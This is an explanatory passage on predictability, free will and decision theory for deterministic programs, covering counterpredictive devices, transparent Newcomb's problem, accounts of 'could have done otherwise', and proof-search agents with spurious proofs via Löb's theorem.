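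In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that you need not believe any forecast of your choice until you have made up your mind. Suppose you are deciding between porridge and prunes, and a scientist who can observe your whole brain forecasts prunes. The forecast is based on the state of your brain before you hear it. Believing it would change your brain, so the forecast might no longer follow. The scientist can try to allow for this effect, but must then allow for the effect of the adjusted forecast, and so on. MacKay thought this distinguished voluntary acts from involuntary ones such as sneezing, which someone could in principle predict correctly even if you heard the prediction.

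The scientist may be able to find a fixed point, a forecast that will still be right after you believe it, and this complicates the argument. But the follower shows why MacKay might not have been persuaded. It would be right to believe the announcement 1 and equally right to believe the announcement 2, so it has no reason to accept one over the other before it chooses. On Rummens and Cuypers's reading, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the agent heard or believed it. They find this notion of truth implausible, because it makes the truth of a prediction independent of events that help to cause the predicted act. By that standard, no statement about a future human choice would be true or false. But a silent scientist who writes down "prunes" can still be right, even if you would have had no reason to believe the note.

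The philosopher Michael Scriven made a bolder claim in 1965. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* describes a person who wants to avoid doing what a predictor expects. The predictor doesn't reveal the forecast, but the avoider has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, works out the forecast independently, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply a false prediction or none at all.

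In their reply, *Scriven on human unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven needs both the predictor and the avoider to have enough time. Even if both have perfect knowledge and never make a mistake, how much one must calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each can only find out what the other will do by working through all of the other's steps. Then each needs more steps than the other, so either could have enough time, but not both. Scriven may give his avoider any possible ability, but he can't assume that it's possible for both to have enough time.

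This objection works against Scriven's version but not against the contrarian, which receives the forecast and can defy it with one subtraction. Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to reveal its forecast at a fixed time before the act. Without that requirement, an extremely fast predictor could wait until the avoider no longer had time to react, which would hardly count as predicting. They also find a separate mistake in Scriven's conclusion, since the information can logically imply what the avoider will do even though no predictor in the avoider's world can announce it correctly.

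In 1968 Alvin Goldman argued that in some possible deterministic universes, a person could read a complete and correct "book of life" about themselves without making it false. Each passage about a future choice works like an announcement to one of the three programs. The book can be correct if the reader is a follower, or would make the described choice anyway, but a single passage that provokes the reader into doing the opposite makes the book false.

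Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible but regard it as a quirk that depends on many separate conditions. A rough calculation supports them. For a two-way choice, three of the reader's four possible responses to a forecast have a fixed point, meaning that some forecast stays accurate after the reader sees it. If the four responses are equally likely and independent across choices, the chance that a fully accurate forecast exists for 20 choices is 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 300, and a book of life would cover far more choices than that.

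### Could a perfect predictor meet a contrarian?

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what physics implies about such encounters. Her "counterpredictive device" is a box with a red and a green light that flashes red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. Such a device would be easy to build in a deterministic universe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew the position of every particle and all the forces at work. If such an intelligence existed inside the universe and had to tell the device its prediction, either the prediction would be wrong or the device would malfunction.

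Ismael answers that determinism doesn't make such a being possible. In Newtonian physics, the state of the whole universe settles the future, but no list of particular past events does, because an object missing from the list could always exert a force that changes the outcome. The predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and it could gather facts forever without learning that. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here tomorrow can depend on distant events whose effects have not reached us today. The facts that settle what the device will do can't all reach the predictor in time for it to make a prediction and feed it in.

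This explains why nobody inside the universe can predict everything, but a predictor facing the contrarian doesn't need to. It has the code and may control the only input, so a complete description of the universe would not help it. Ismael also observes that every route from the past to the device's output goes through the prediction, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction, and any answer it gives interferes with the result. In her version with no delay, a predictor is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", and neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

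Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that one can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They compare the paradox to the claim that I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow and that you choose not to because you hear my prediction. This claim is incoherent whether or not the world is deterministic. The same problem arises for an omniscient being that receives information from the future instead of calculating it.

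Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the encounter is logically impossible but still wants to know why. He finds it mysterious that a device operating tomorrow could prevent a predictor from knowing something today. He prefers an explanation that Ismael defended in 2016 and later gave up. It relies on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future. If the future contains a working counterpredictive device, a predictor inside the universe can't already know all the laws.

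Garrett and Joaquin's answer seems to be enough for programs. The contrarian's code exists in full before the run, whatever the laws of nature are, and no announcement satisfies *x* = 3 − *x*. Syrakos similarly argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox shows only that one can't successfully predict something while acting to disprove the prediction, and that it reveals nothing about determinism.

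The paradox's implications for freedom are less clear. Lloyd argued that people feel free because they have no general shortcut for predicting their own decisions. Ismael objects that the computational argument is unnecessary, because even if people had such a shortcut, they could look at its prediction and do the opposite. She thinks this ability better explains why people feel free. But the contrarian can do the same with one line of code, and few people would call it free.

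Rummens and Cuypers say that being unpredictable is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. If you have good reasons to help your neighbour fix a shed, you can do so freely even if someone has predicted that you will. They think "take-it-or-leave-it control" may be more relevant. This is the ability to accept some forecasts and reject others for a reason, such as discovering that the predictor is trying to manipulate you. A deterministic program can do this too if its input includes the reason.

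### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In his book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The agent can therefore learn the prediction by looking at the second box, which is full if the predictor forecast one-boxing and empty if it forecast two-boxing.

If the predictor tried to match the box to the agent's actual choice, it would face the same difficulties as an announcer. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't is a follower, so the predictor would be right either way. An agent that does the reverse is a contrarian, so the predictor would be wrong either way. Drescher's rule avoids both problems. The predictor checks only what the agent would do on seeing the full box, and puts in the million if the agent would then take that box alone. In the style of Slepnev's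 function, this becomes:

```
def world():
    box2 = 1000000 if agent("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if box2 > 0 else "empty"
    return box2 + (1000 if agent(seen) == 2 else 0)
```

The agent's policy, its whole mapping from inputs to actions, now has two entries, one for each thing it might see. That makes four possible policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent actually sees | Payoff |
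|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | full | $1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | full | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | empty | $0 |
| take both | take both | empty | $1,000 |

Every policy now has exactly one outcome. In the third row, the predictor correctly concludes that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box. The prediction is still correct, because the predictor predicted only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

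No policy earns $1,001,000. An agent that sees the million could add $1,000 by taking both boxes, but the predictor doesn't give the million to agents that would do this. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, as it does when the box is opaque. Evidential decision theory, at least in its standard form, now recommends this too, because an agent that can already see the money learns nothing more about it from its own choice. Agents that follow either theory therefore see an empty box and leave with $1,000.

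The first two policies pay the same only because the predictor never makes a mistake. If it mispredicts the agent's response to a full box 1% of the time, always taking one box pays $990,000 on average. Taking one if the box is full and both if it is empty pays $990,010, because the agent still collects $1,000 when a mistake leaves the box empty. Always taking both pays $11,000, and the contrarian policy pays $10,010.

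The listing also calls agent("full") at the start of every run, even if the box will end up empty. An agent that seems to see a million may therefore be inside the predictor's check, where the full box is only an input, so Neal's causal reason for taking one box applies even to that agent.

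## In what sense could a deterministic program have done otherwise?

Drescher's game with transparent boxes allows four policies, but any particular program follows only one. Calling the other three "options" implies that the program could have acted differently, which some philosophers argue is impossible in a deterministic world.

A small example helps to compare the arguments. A delivery robot has stopped at a fork in a corridor, and its program takes the floor map as input:

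```
def planner(floor_map):
    minutes = {}
    for move in ["left", "right"]:
        minutes[move] = travel_time(move, floor_map)
    return min(minutes, key=minutes.get)
```

The function travel_time() calculates how long the delivery would take after each move, and the last line returns the faster move. On today's map the delivery takes 4 minutes by the left route and 5 by the right, so the robot goes left. Could it have gone right?

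### The consequence argument

The best-known case for answering no comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who set it out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He imagines a judge who could save a prisoner by raising his hand, but who decides after careful thought to leave it down. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth and the laws of nature together entail that his hand stays down.
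2. So if he could have raised it, he could have made false either a truth about that distant past or a law of nature.
3. He could do neither.
4. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Determinism in this sense is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* puts it, a contingent and empirical claim about the laws of nature. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore keep free will by denying that the laws are deterministic. That doesn't help the robot, because the version for a program starts from logic instead of physics:

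1. The code of planner() and today's map together entail the output "left".
2. So if the program could have returned "right", it could have made it false that it had this code and this map.
3. Nothing the program does during the run can make that false.
4. So the program could not have returned "right".

David Lewis answered van Inwagen in a 1981 paper, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, where he distinguished two senses of "could have made it false." In the strong sense, the judge could have done something that would itself have broken a law of nature or caused something else to break one. In the weak sense, the judge could have done something such that, if he had done it, some law would not have held. Lewis claimed only the weak ability. He thought that if the judge had raised his hand, events would have departed from the actual laws shortly beforehand, perhaps in a few of the judge's neurons,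 and that raising the hand would not have caused that departure.

The same distinction applies to the robot. If it had gone right, something earlier would have been different, such as a number on the map, a line of the code or a bit in the robot's memory. But turning right would not have caused that earlier difference. In the strong sense, then, step 3 is true but step 2 doesn't follow. In the weak sense, step 2 holds, but step 3 becomes the claim that the program could not have done anything that would have required a different map or different code. Anyone who thinks the robot could have gone right will deny that claim.

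Lewis's reply blocks the argument, but it doesn't show that the robot was able to go right. If a marble that rolled left at the fork had instead rolled right, something earlier would also have been different, but nobody thinks the marble had a choice. To distinguish the robot from the marble, we need an account of what an ability is.

### Cutting the output line

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They pictured the world as a set of boxes that send each other signals at every tick of a clock. To find out what a box can do, they imagined disconnecting its output lines and feeding signals into those lines from outside. The box can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would lead to it.

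Their example has three boxes. Box 2 keeps a running total that starts at 0. Box 1 sends it a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick, while box 3 never adds anything. The total therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. But if we cut the line from box 1 and send a 1 at the first tick instead, the total becomes 1, so box 1 could have made the total 1 although it never will. Box 3 could not have, because whatever we send on its line, box 1 still adds 2 at the first tick and the total jumps past 1.

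By this test the robot could have gone right, because it goes down the right-hand corridor if we disconnect planner() and send the signal "right" to the motors. McCarthy and Hayes think a reasoning program should use roughly this notion of "could", because it hasn't yet computed what it will do.

Whether a deterministic program could have done otherwise depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. If we treat a person as a box whose outputs are the movements of the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. Drawing the boundary at the nerves that lead to the muscles rules this out, but it still implies that he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. If we draw it further in, where decisions leave an imagined "organ of will", he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't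 know it. If we kept narrowing the notion, he could do only what he actually does, and the word "can" would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best place for the boundary and that people use several notions of "can", sometimes in one sentence.

Whether a program could have done otherwise also depends on how we divide the world into parts. A Martian might treat all the heads in a room as one part and all the bodies as another. McCarthy and Hayes reply that few systems can be divided into parts that exchange only a little information, so a system with one such division is unlikely to have another that is quite different. They infer that there is an objective reason to prefer our usual division into people and things.

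A critic can object that the test bypasses the program. It shows what the motors would do with the signal "right", but van Inwagen asked whether planner() could have sent it. McCarthy and Hayes accept that, on some versions of their definition, what a box can do depends on its position, not its contents. If we replaced planner() with a brick, "right" on the same wire would still turn the robot, so by this test the brick could have gone right too.

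### Programs that compare their options

McCarthy's later account does depend on a program's internal workings. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2005) requires the program to work out the consequences of alternative actions and then do the one whose consequences it prefers. The first step uses a theory that gives a result for each action without specifying which action will occur. The second step adds the preference, which determines the action. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can take an action that leaves him with $2 million or one that leaves him with $1 million. The theory gives both results, and John's preference for wealth then entails that he takes the first action.

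The robot qualifies, because planner() calculates both travel times before it returns anything. If we replaced planner() with a huge table that lists the right answer for every possible map, the robot would behave in the same way, but on this account it would no longer have free will. McCarthy accepts this consequence. Chess programs normally look ahead, but Ken Thompson's programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces looked up each move in a table. McCarthy denies that those programs chose their moves in his sense.

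He thought one could test animals for the same ability. An ape would pull a lever to send a prize through six baffles, each of which deflects it towards the ape or towards a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape learned on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it could work out the prize's path in its head.

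Drescher makes a similar distinction in *Good and Real*. A "situation-action machine" has rules that link each situation directly to an action, while a "choice machine" works out the consequences of its possible actions and selects one by comparing them. McCarthy, who saw the book before publication, thought Drescher's notion matched his own fairly well.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, uses a simple search to explain why a deterministic program would treat an action it won't take as possible. A planner starts from the current state and keeps adding states it knows how to reach until it has added the goal. It has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. In people, Yudkowsky thinks, the label "reachable" feels like being able to do something. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that all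 actions but one should be labeled "impossible", which conflicts with how the search feels.

On this view, "I could jump off that cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump off that cliff" can both be true. The first means that I would jump if I chose to, and the second means that my brain will never make that choice. Yudkowsky also distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

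The obvious objection is that a search can label an option as open whether or not the robot is able to take it. Suppose the robot's steering has jammed so that it can only turn left, and planner() has no information about the fault. The program still calculates a time for the right-hand route and treats it as open, but the robot can't go that way. Or suppose the steering works but a programmer has deleted "right" from the list of moves. The search never evaluates the right-hand corridor, although the motors could take the robot there.

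Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He wants people to replace "I could achieve X" with "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted", which is false of the robot when its steering is jammed. But whether the new sentence is true depends on what the action would lead to in the world, as in McCarthy and Hayes's account. The label explains why the program has to consider going right, but it doesn't determine whether the program can go right.

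A program's ignorance of its future output is also not enough to make it able to do otherwise. The forum post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* equates that ability with this ignorance, citing the halting problem, but doesn't endorse the idea. As a commenter noted, the limit doesn't apply to many particular programs. It doesn't apply to the robot's program, for example. If planner() first ran a copy of itself and stored the answer, it would know its choice in advance, and the steering would work exactly as before.

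### Changing the circumstances slightly

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, trace the belief that free will and determinism conflict to confused ideas about possibility. They ask whether a chess program that lost a game could have castled. In one sense the answer depends on the rules, which forbid castling if the king has already moved. If castling was legal, rerunning the program from exactly the same state would only repeat what it did. They propose varying the circumstances slightly and checking whether the program castles in any of the variations. One might change the random seed or give the program another second to search.

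Daniel Dennett had used this method in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) to discuss a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. Dennett thinks we should consider situations that differ slightly from the actual one and see whether Austin holes the putt in some of them. Similarly, a steamship travelling at 20 knots can be capable of 25, even though it would still be doing 20 under exactly the same conditions.

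By this test, the robot could have gone right, because a few people blocking the left-hand corridor would have made the right-hand route faster. But if the right-hand route took 40 minutes instead of 5, no small change in the traffic would send the robot that way. The test then seems to imply that the robot could not have gone right, although its steering works just as well. Allowing bigger changes would avoid this, but we would then have to specify how big they can be.

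Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, makes the more basic objection that similar situations can show what Austin would or might have done, but not what he could have done. Suppose a duck's quack put him off but also made him want to attempt the putt. Without the duck, he would probably not have tried, so he would have been unlikely to hole it, but we might still agree that he could have. Asking instead what he *could* have done in the similar situations doesn't help, because answering that would require another set of situations, and so on.

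On Steward's view, "Austin could have holed it" attributes an ability to Austin in the actual situation. Someone who says "I could have turned left at that junction" is remembering that there was no obstacle, no sign forbidding it and nobody with a gun to her head, rather than surveying alternative worlds. Similarly, to judge whether the robot could have gone right, we would check its steering and look for obstacles in the corridor.

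Steward also criticises Dennett's claim that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. Dennett uses the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells survive by deflecting or destroying others that would have damaged them. Dennett argues that these patterns avoid harm, so some harm is avoidable and not everything is inevitable. Steward replies that if the harm could have happened in the sense that it happens when the grid is slightly changed, there is also a sense in which it could not, since it never happens when the grid is left exactly as it was. Dennett doesn't explain why we should stop worrying about the second sense, and people who fear determinism are usually asking about the actual situation.

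But Steward thinks that if determinism means that only one future is physically possible, it contradicts everyday claims about what people could have done, and she takes this as a reason to doubt that our world is deterministic. She grants that the Game of Life may contain no alternative possibilities. So although her account of ability seems to fit the robot, she could consistently deny that a robot in a fully deterministic world could have gone right.

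### Beliefs, desires and the level of the agent

Decision theorists also need an account of "can", because they have to specify which options an agent should compare. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, contrasts falling out of a helicopter, where the agent goes down whatever she thinks or wants, with reaching a junction on a hike, where the path she takes depends on her beliefs and desires. He calls a decision "available" if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says an agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about.

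The change in your state of mind has to lead to the act through a decision. Some change would result in your believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but you can't adopt that belief by deciding to. Schwarz grants that in another sense of "can", determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do. He considers that sense irrelevant to decision theory, which computer scientists apply to artificial agents whose actions they can predict from the agents' design and input.

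If we treat the map as the robot's beliefs and short travel times as what it desires, a different map would have led to the decision "right", and that decision would have taken the robot right. This is true even if the actual right-hand route takes 40 minutes, because the variation in beliefs doesn't have to be small. It does have to be possible, but Schwarz leaves open what that means. He asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for someone with a severe fear of spiders. Yudkowsky's phrase "if I wanted" raises the same difficulty for a person who could not have wanted to.

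The philosopher Christian List argues that the alternatives exist at the level where we describe a person as an agent. We might explain someone's behaviour by saying that she is at a junction and wants to get home, without mentioning the positions of her atoms. Many arrangements of atoms fit that description, and the laws of physics might lead from some of them to a left turn and from others to a right turn. Each arrangement then has only one physically possible future, but the person, described as an agent, has two. List thinks that possibilities at this level are as real as those in physics, because our best explanations of behaviour rely on them.

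This works less well for a program. If we describe the robot only as "at the fork with a parcel to deliver", some machines that fit the description go left and others go right. If we add the map and the rule for choosing, all of them go left, and we still haven't described any atoms. The program is therefore deterministic at its own level too. List can reply that we have to treat both moves as open to the agent before we can explain its move as a choice. He allows an AI system's algorithm to be deterministic, as long as we have good explanatory reasons to see the system as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. Those reasons are weak for a program as short as planner(), because the code already explains everything, but they would be stronger for a program whose code nobody could follow.

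Four versions of the robot bring out the disagreements. Each cell answers the question "Could it have gone right?"

| | Right-hand route takes 5 minutes | Right-hand route takes 40 minutes | Table replaces planner() | Steering jammed, program unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence argument | no | no | no | no |
| Cut the program's output line (McCarthy and Hayes) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Compare options inside the program (McCarthy, Drescher) | yes | yes | no, it never compares | the program compares, but one option is unreal |
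| Change the circumstances slightly (Taylor and Dennett) | yes | no | yes | no, unless freeing the steering is a slight change |
| Vary beliefs and desires (Schwarz) | yes | yes | only if the table has beliefs | no |

The last two columns suggest that "could have done otherwise" combines two requirements. The robot's body and surroundings must allow the other move, and the program must select its move in the right way. McCarthy and Hayes test for the first, McCarthy's later paper tests for the second, and Schwarz's definition covers both. None of these accounts refutes someone who insists that the robot could have done otherwise only if it could have made the other move with its actual code, its actual map and a working machine. In that sense, it could not have. But a program that used "could" in that sense would have to find out what it was going to do before it could list its options, and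 the list would then contain only that move.

### What else changes along with the choice?

Now suppose that in the morning a dispatcher predicts which corridor the robot will take and sends a lift to the end of it. He correctly predicts "left". If the robot had gone right, would the lift have been waiting at the end of the right corridor?

Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, shows that the answer depends on how the designers of an agent represent its options. She uses causal diagrams of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, in which each variable depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. To work out what would happen in some hypothetical case, one sets a variable by hand, ignores its usual causes, and recalculates everything that depends on it. An agent can represent "I could go right" by setting any of three variables:

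- its action;
- its "innards", the physical circuitry between its sensors and its motors;
- the output of the abstract computation that it carries out.

Suppose the dispatcher made his forecast by scanning the robot's circuits. If we change only the robot's action, the scan stays the same and the lift is still on the left. If we instead change the circuits so that the robot goes right, the dispatcher would have found those circuits and sent the lift to the right. Changing the output of the computation also puts the lift on the right.

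Suppose that instead of examining the robot, he ran a copy of planner() sent by the manufacturer. Changing the robot's circuits would not have affected his copy, so an agent that varies its circuits now expects the lift on the left. An agent that varies the output of the computation expects it on the right, because the copy carries out the same computation.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent that varies only its action takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The agent that varies its circuitry and the agent that varies its algorithm's output both take one box if the predictor works by scanning them. Salamon separates these two with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that can't scan the agent but probably runs the same algorithm. The agent that varies the algorithm's output cooperates, while the one that varies its circuitry defects because its circuits have no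 effect on what the opponent does.

At the fork, all three designs assume the robot could go right, but they calculate different travel times for doing so. If waiting for a lift adds two minutes, an agent that varies only its action calculates 4 minutes for left and 7 for right. An agent that varies the output of the computation calculates 4 minutes for left and 5 for right, since it expects the lift to be there either way.

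## How can an agent reason about an action that its own code rules out?

An agent that varies the output of its own computation has to work out what would follow if planner() returned "right", even though on today's map it returns "left". Classical logic makes this too easy. It counts "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so every conditional with a false first half is true. "If planner() returns 'right', the delivery takes 5 minutes" is true, but so is "if planner() returns 'right', the delivery takes no time at all". Logicians call such conditionals vacuously true. In a deterministic universe, as Slepnev (2011) remarks in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, it is then a true fact that a different choice would have made Santa appear. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that chooses whole policies.)

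Anyone who has proved that planner() doesn't return "right" can also prove that returning "right" leads to any outcome at all, however absurd, because a contradiction implies everything. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that this comes to 0/0 for an agent that is certain it won't take the action.

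### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent that plays Newcomb's problem by looking for proofs. It can read the code of both agent() and world(). In the style of the earlier listings, it looks roughly like this:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = 2, -1
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof shows "agent() == A implies world() == U":
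            if U > best_payoff:
                best_action, best_payoff = A, U
    return best_action
```

The first line inside the function sets a default, two-boxing, which matters only if the search finds nothing. The loop goes through every proof up to a fixed length. Whenever a proof shows that some action A implies some payoff U, the agent compares U with the best payoff so far and keeps the better one. After the last proof, it returns the action with the highest payoff.

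In Newcomb's problem, the search soon proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of world(), so the agent doesn't need to examine its own. The assumption "agent() returns 1" applies to every call of agent(), so the forecast and the choice change together. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

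It is less obvious why the search doesn't also turn up a proof that two-boxing pays a billion. The agent doesn't two-box, so that conditional is true. A comment under the post spells out the argument, which assumes that the proof system proves only true statements:

1. The agent returns some action *x*. Since it really does return *x*, the only payoff that anyone can prove for *x* is the one the agent actually gets.
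2. Suppose the search also found two different payoffs for the other action, *y*. The function world() can't return both, so together the two proofs show that the agent doesn't return *y*.
3. By the principle of explosion, one can then prove that *y* leads to any payoff, including one higher than the payoff for *x*.
4. The search would find that proof too, and the agent would return *y*.
5. But it returns *x*. So the search finds at most one payoff for each action.

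The length limit in step 4 must leave room for the few extra lines needed to apply the principle of explosion. If it does, the search will find only the easy theorems about 1,000,000 and 1,000.

A predictor can prove that agent() returns 1 by writing out the agent's whole run, including its proof search. This proof is too long for the agent's own search to reach. If a short proof existed, the agent would find it, use it to prove that two-boxing has a huge payoff, and take both boxes, which would make the original proof wrong.

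One could get the same answer in this example by replacing every call to agent() with 1, running world(), and then doing the same with 2. A proof search is more useful when the predictor has a copy of the agent under another name. Suppose world() calls agent2(), a differently written program that provably returns the same value. Substitution would miss that call, but the search can prove that the two programs agree and take account of it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, count this as an advantage over diagrams, where the designer has to mark which parts of the world depend on the agent's algorithm. (A counterpossible is a conditional about something logically impossible.)

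The agent looks for provable conditionals, and merely true ones would not be enough. Another comment on Slepnev's post gives an example in which action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent gets probabilities for various conditionals from another part of the program. "If I do 1, I get 1" and "if I do 2, I get 5" are each rated 99% likely, so the agent does 2 and gets 5. This makes both conditionals true, the first one vacuously, because the agent didn't do 1. The agent has believed nothing false, but it has missed out on 995. We therefore can't identify a bad source of conditionals just by counting the false ones.

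### Taking $5 when $10 is on offer

Proofs can mislead an agent too, even in a choice with no predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant's version has an agent that looks for a reason to take the $5 and takes the $10 if it finds none:

```
def universe():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5

def agent():
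    for proof in all_proofs(max_length):
        if proof shows "agent() == 5 implies universe() == x, and
                        agent() == 10 implies universe() == y", with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The payoffs *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Demski and Garrabrant write this as □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*, where □*P* means "*P* is provable".

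For the five-and-ten problem, let *P* be the statement "if agent() returns 5, the payoff is 5, and if agent() returns 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The search finds this proof, or an earlier one that also favours the $5, and agent() returns 5.
3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of *P* is vacuously true.
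5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the two listings, so the proof system can go through them itself and prove this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 5 has to establish that the system can *prove* the conditional "if *P* is provable, then *P*". *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle about what goes wrong if the conditional only has to be true. It is automatically true when *P* isn't provable, so every unprovable statement, such as 2 = 1, would be true.

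Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *P* a "spurious proof". The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, and it could prove this only because it rejects the $10. More thought won't correct the mistake, because *P* is true of this agent. A person who knows she will take the $10 may have an equally absurd belief, for example that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief does no harm because it concerns the worse bill, but the agent's belief leads it to reject the better one.

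This agent is somewhat rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it stops at the first proof that favours the $5. Slepnev's agent keeps searching and remembers the highest payoff, so it will take the $10 bill as long as its length limit allows the obvious proof that the bill pays $10. But that proof may be hard to find. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long calculation to the part of the universe that pays $10. A genuine proof of the $10 payoff has to work through the calculation, whereas a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches that code. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ends by paying $0 instead of $10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to take the $5 bill, which is the right choice, but for a bad reason.

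The post also describes an agent that relies on someone else to find proofs. It checks every step of the proof it receives and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. Using Löb's theorem in the same way, the supplier can give it a valid proof that $5 is the best it can do, and the agent takes the $5. Checking proofs therefore doesn't protect an agent from a supplier who chooses which proofs to send.

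### Checking the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein define an agent that searches in a different order. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks for each one whether any action provably leads to it, and takes the first such action it finds. If it finds none, it takes the action that comes first alphabetically.

In one example, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It gets 3 if it defects while the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates while the copy defects. The agent first looks for an action that it can prove earns 3. Cooperating can't earn 3, and neither can defecting, because the copy would also defect. The agent then tries 2, proves that cooperating earns it, and cooperates. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, proves that taking the $10 bill earns that amount, and takes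 the bill without considering whether it might pay nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why spurious proofs can't hurt this agent when it reasons about itself. Suppose the system could prove that the agent won't take action *a*. Then it could prove anything about what follows from taking *a*, including that *a* leads to the best outcome. The agent would find a proof for the best outcome in its first round, and would take either *a* or another action that provably leads there. It can't take *a*, because then the system would have proved something false. So it takes the other action and gets the best outcome. If the system can't rule out any action, then all the proofs the agent finds are genuine.

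This reliability requires more than any real computer can provide. To move from 3 to 2, the agent has to know that no proof about 3 exists, however long. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can ask the oracle about a program that searches for a proof about 3 and stops if it finds one. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best action, not build something that finds it. They are more concerned that the method needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome. No such proof exists if the outcome depends on chance, and the axioms may also be too weak to prove the outcome if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

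The method can also fail badly when used to evaluate a different program. Suppose a program can choose High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and its entire code is "return Low". Someone uses the method to find the program's best available action, and the search checks Med before High. Because the code provably never returns Med, the statement "if this program returns Med, the payoff is 3" is provable, and the method picks Med even though High is the best action. Soares and Fallenstein note that this can happen whenever a program provably won't take some action. Slepnev had already warned that his agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent the way it reasons about itself.

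So the method works for an agent that is still choosing, but not for a predictor who has worked out the program's choice and wants to know whether another choice would have been better. Knowing the program's choice makes every conditional about the other choices provable.

Even without spurious proofs, a proof-search agent can do worse than a less capable opponent. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier paper, a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the dollar amount they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't understand the agent's code but has heard that it predicts people very well, so he writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent simulates him, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. Every conditional it used was sensible, but like the agent that ran its predictor and took both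 boxes, it lost by treating the other player's move as settled.

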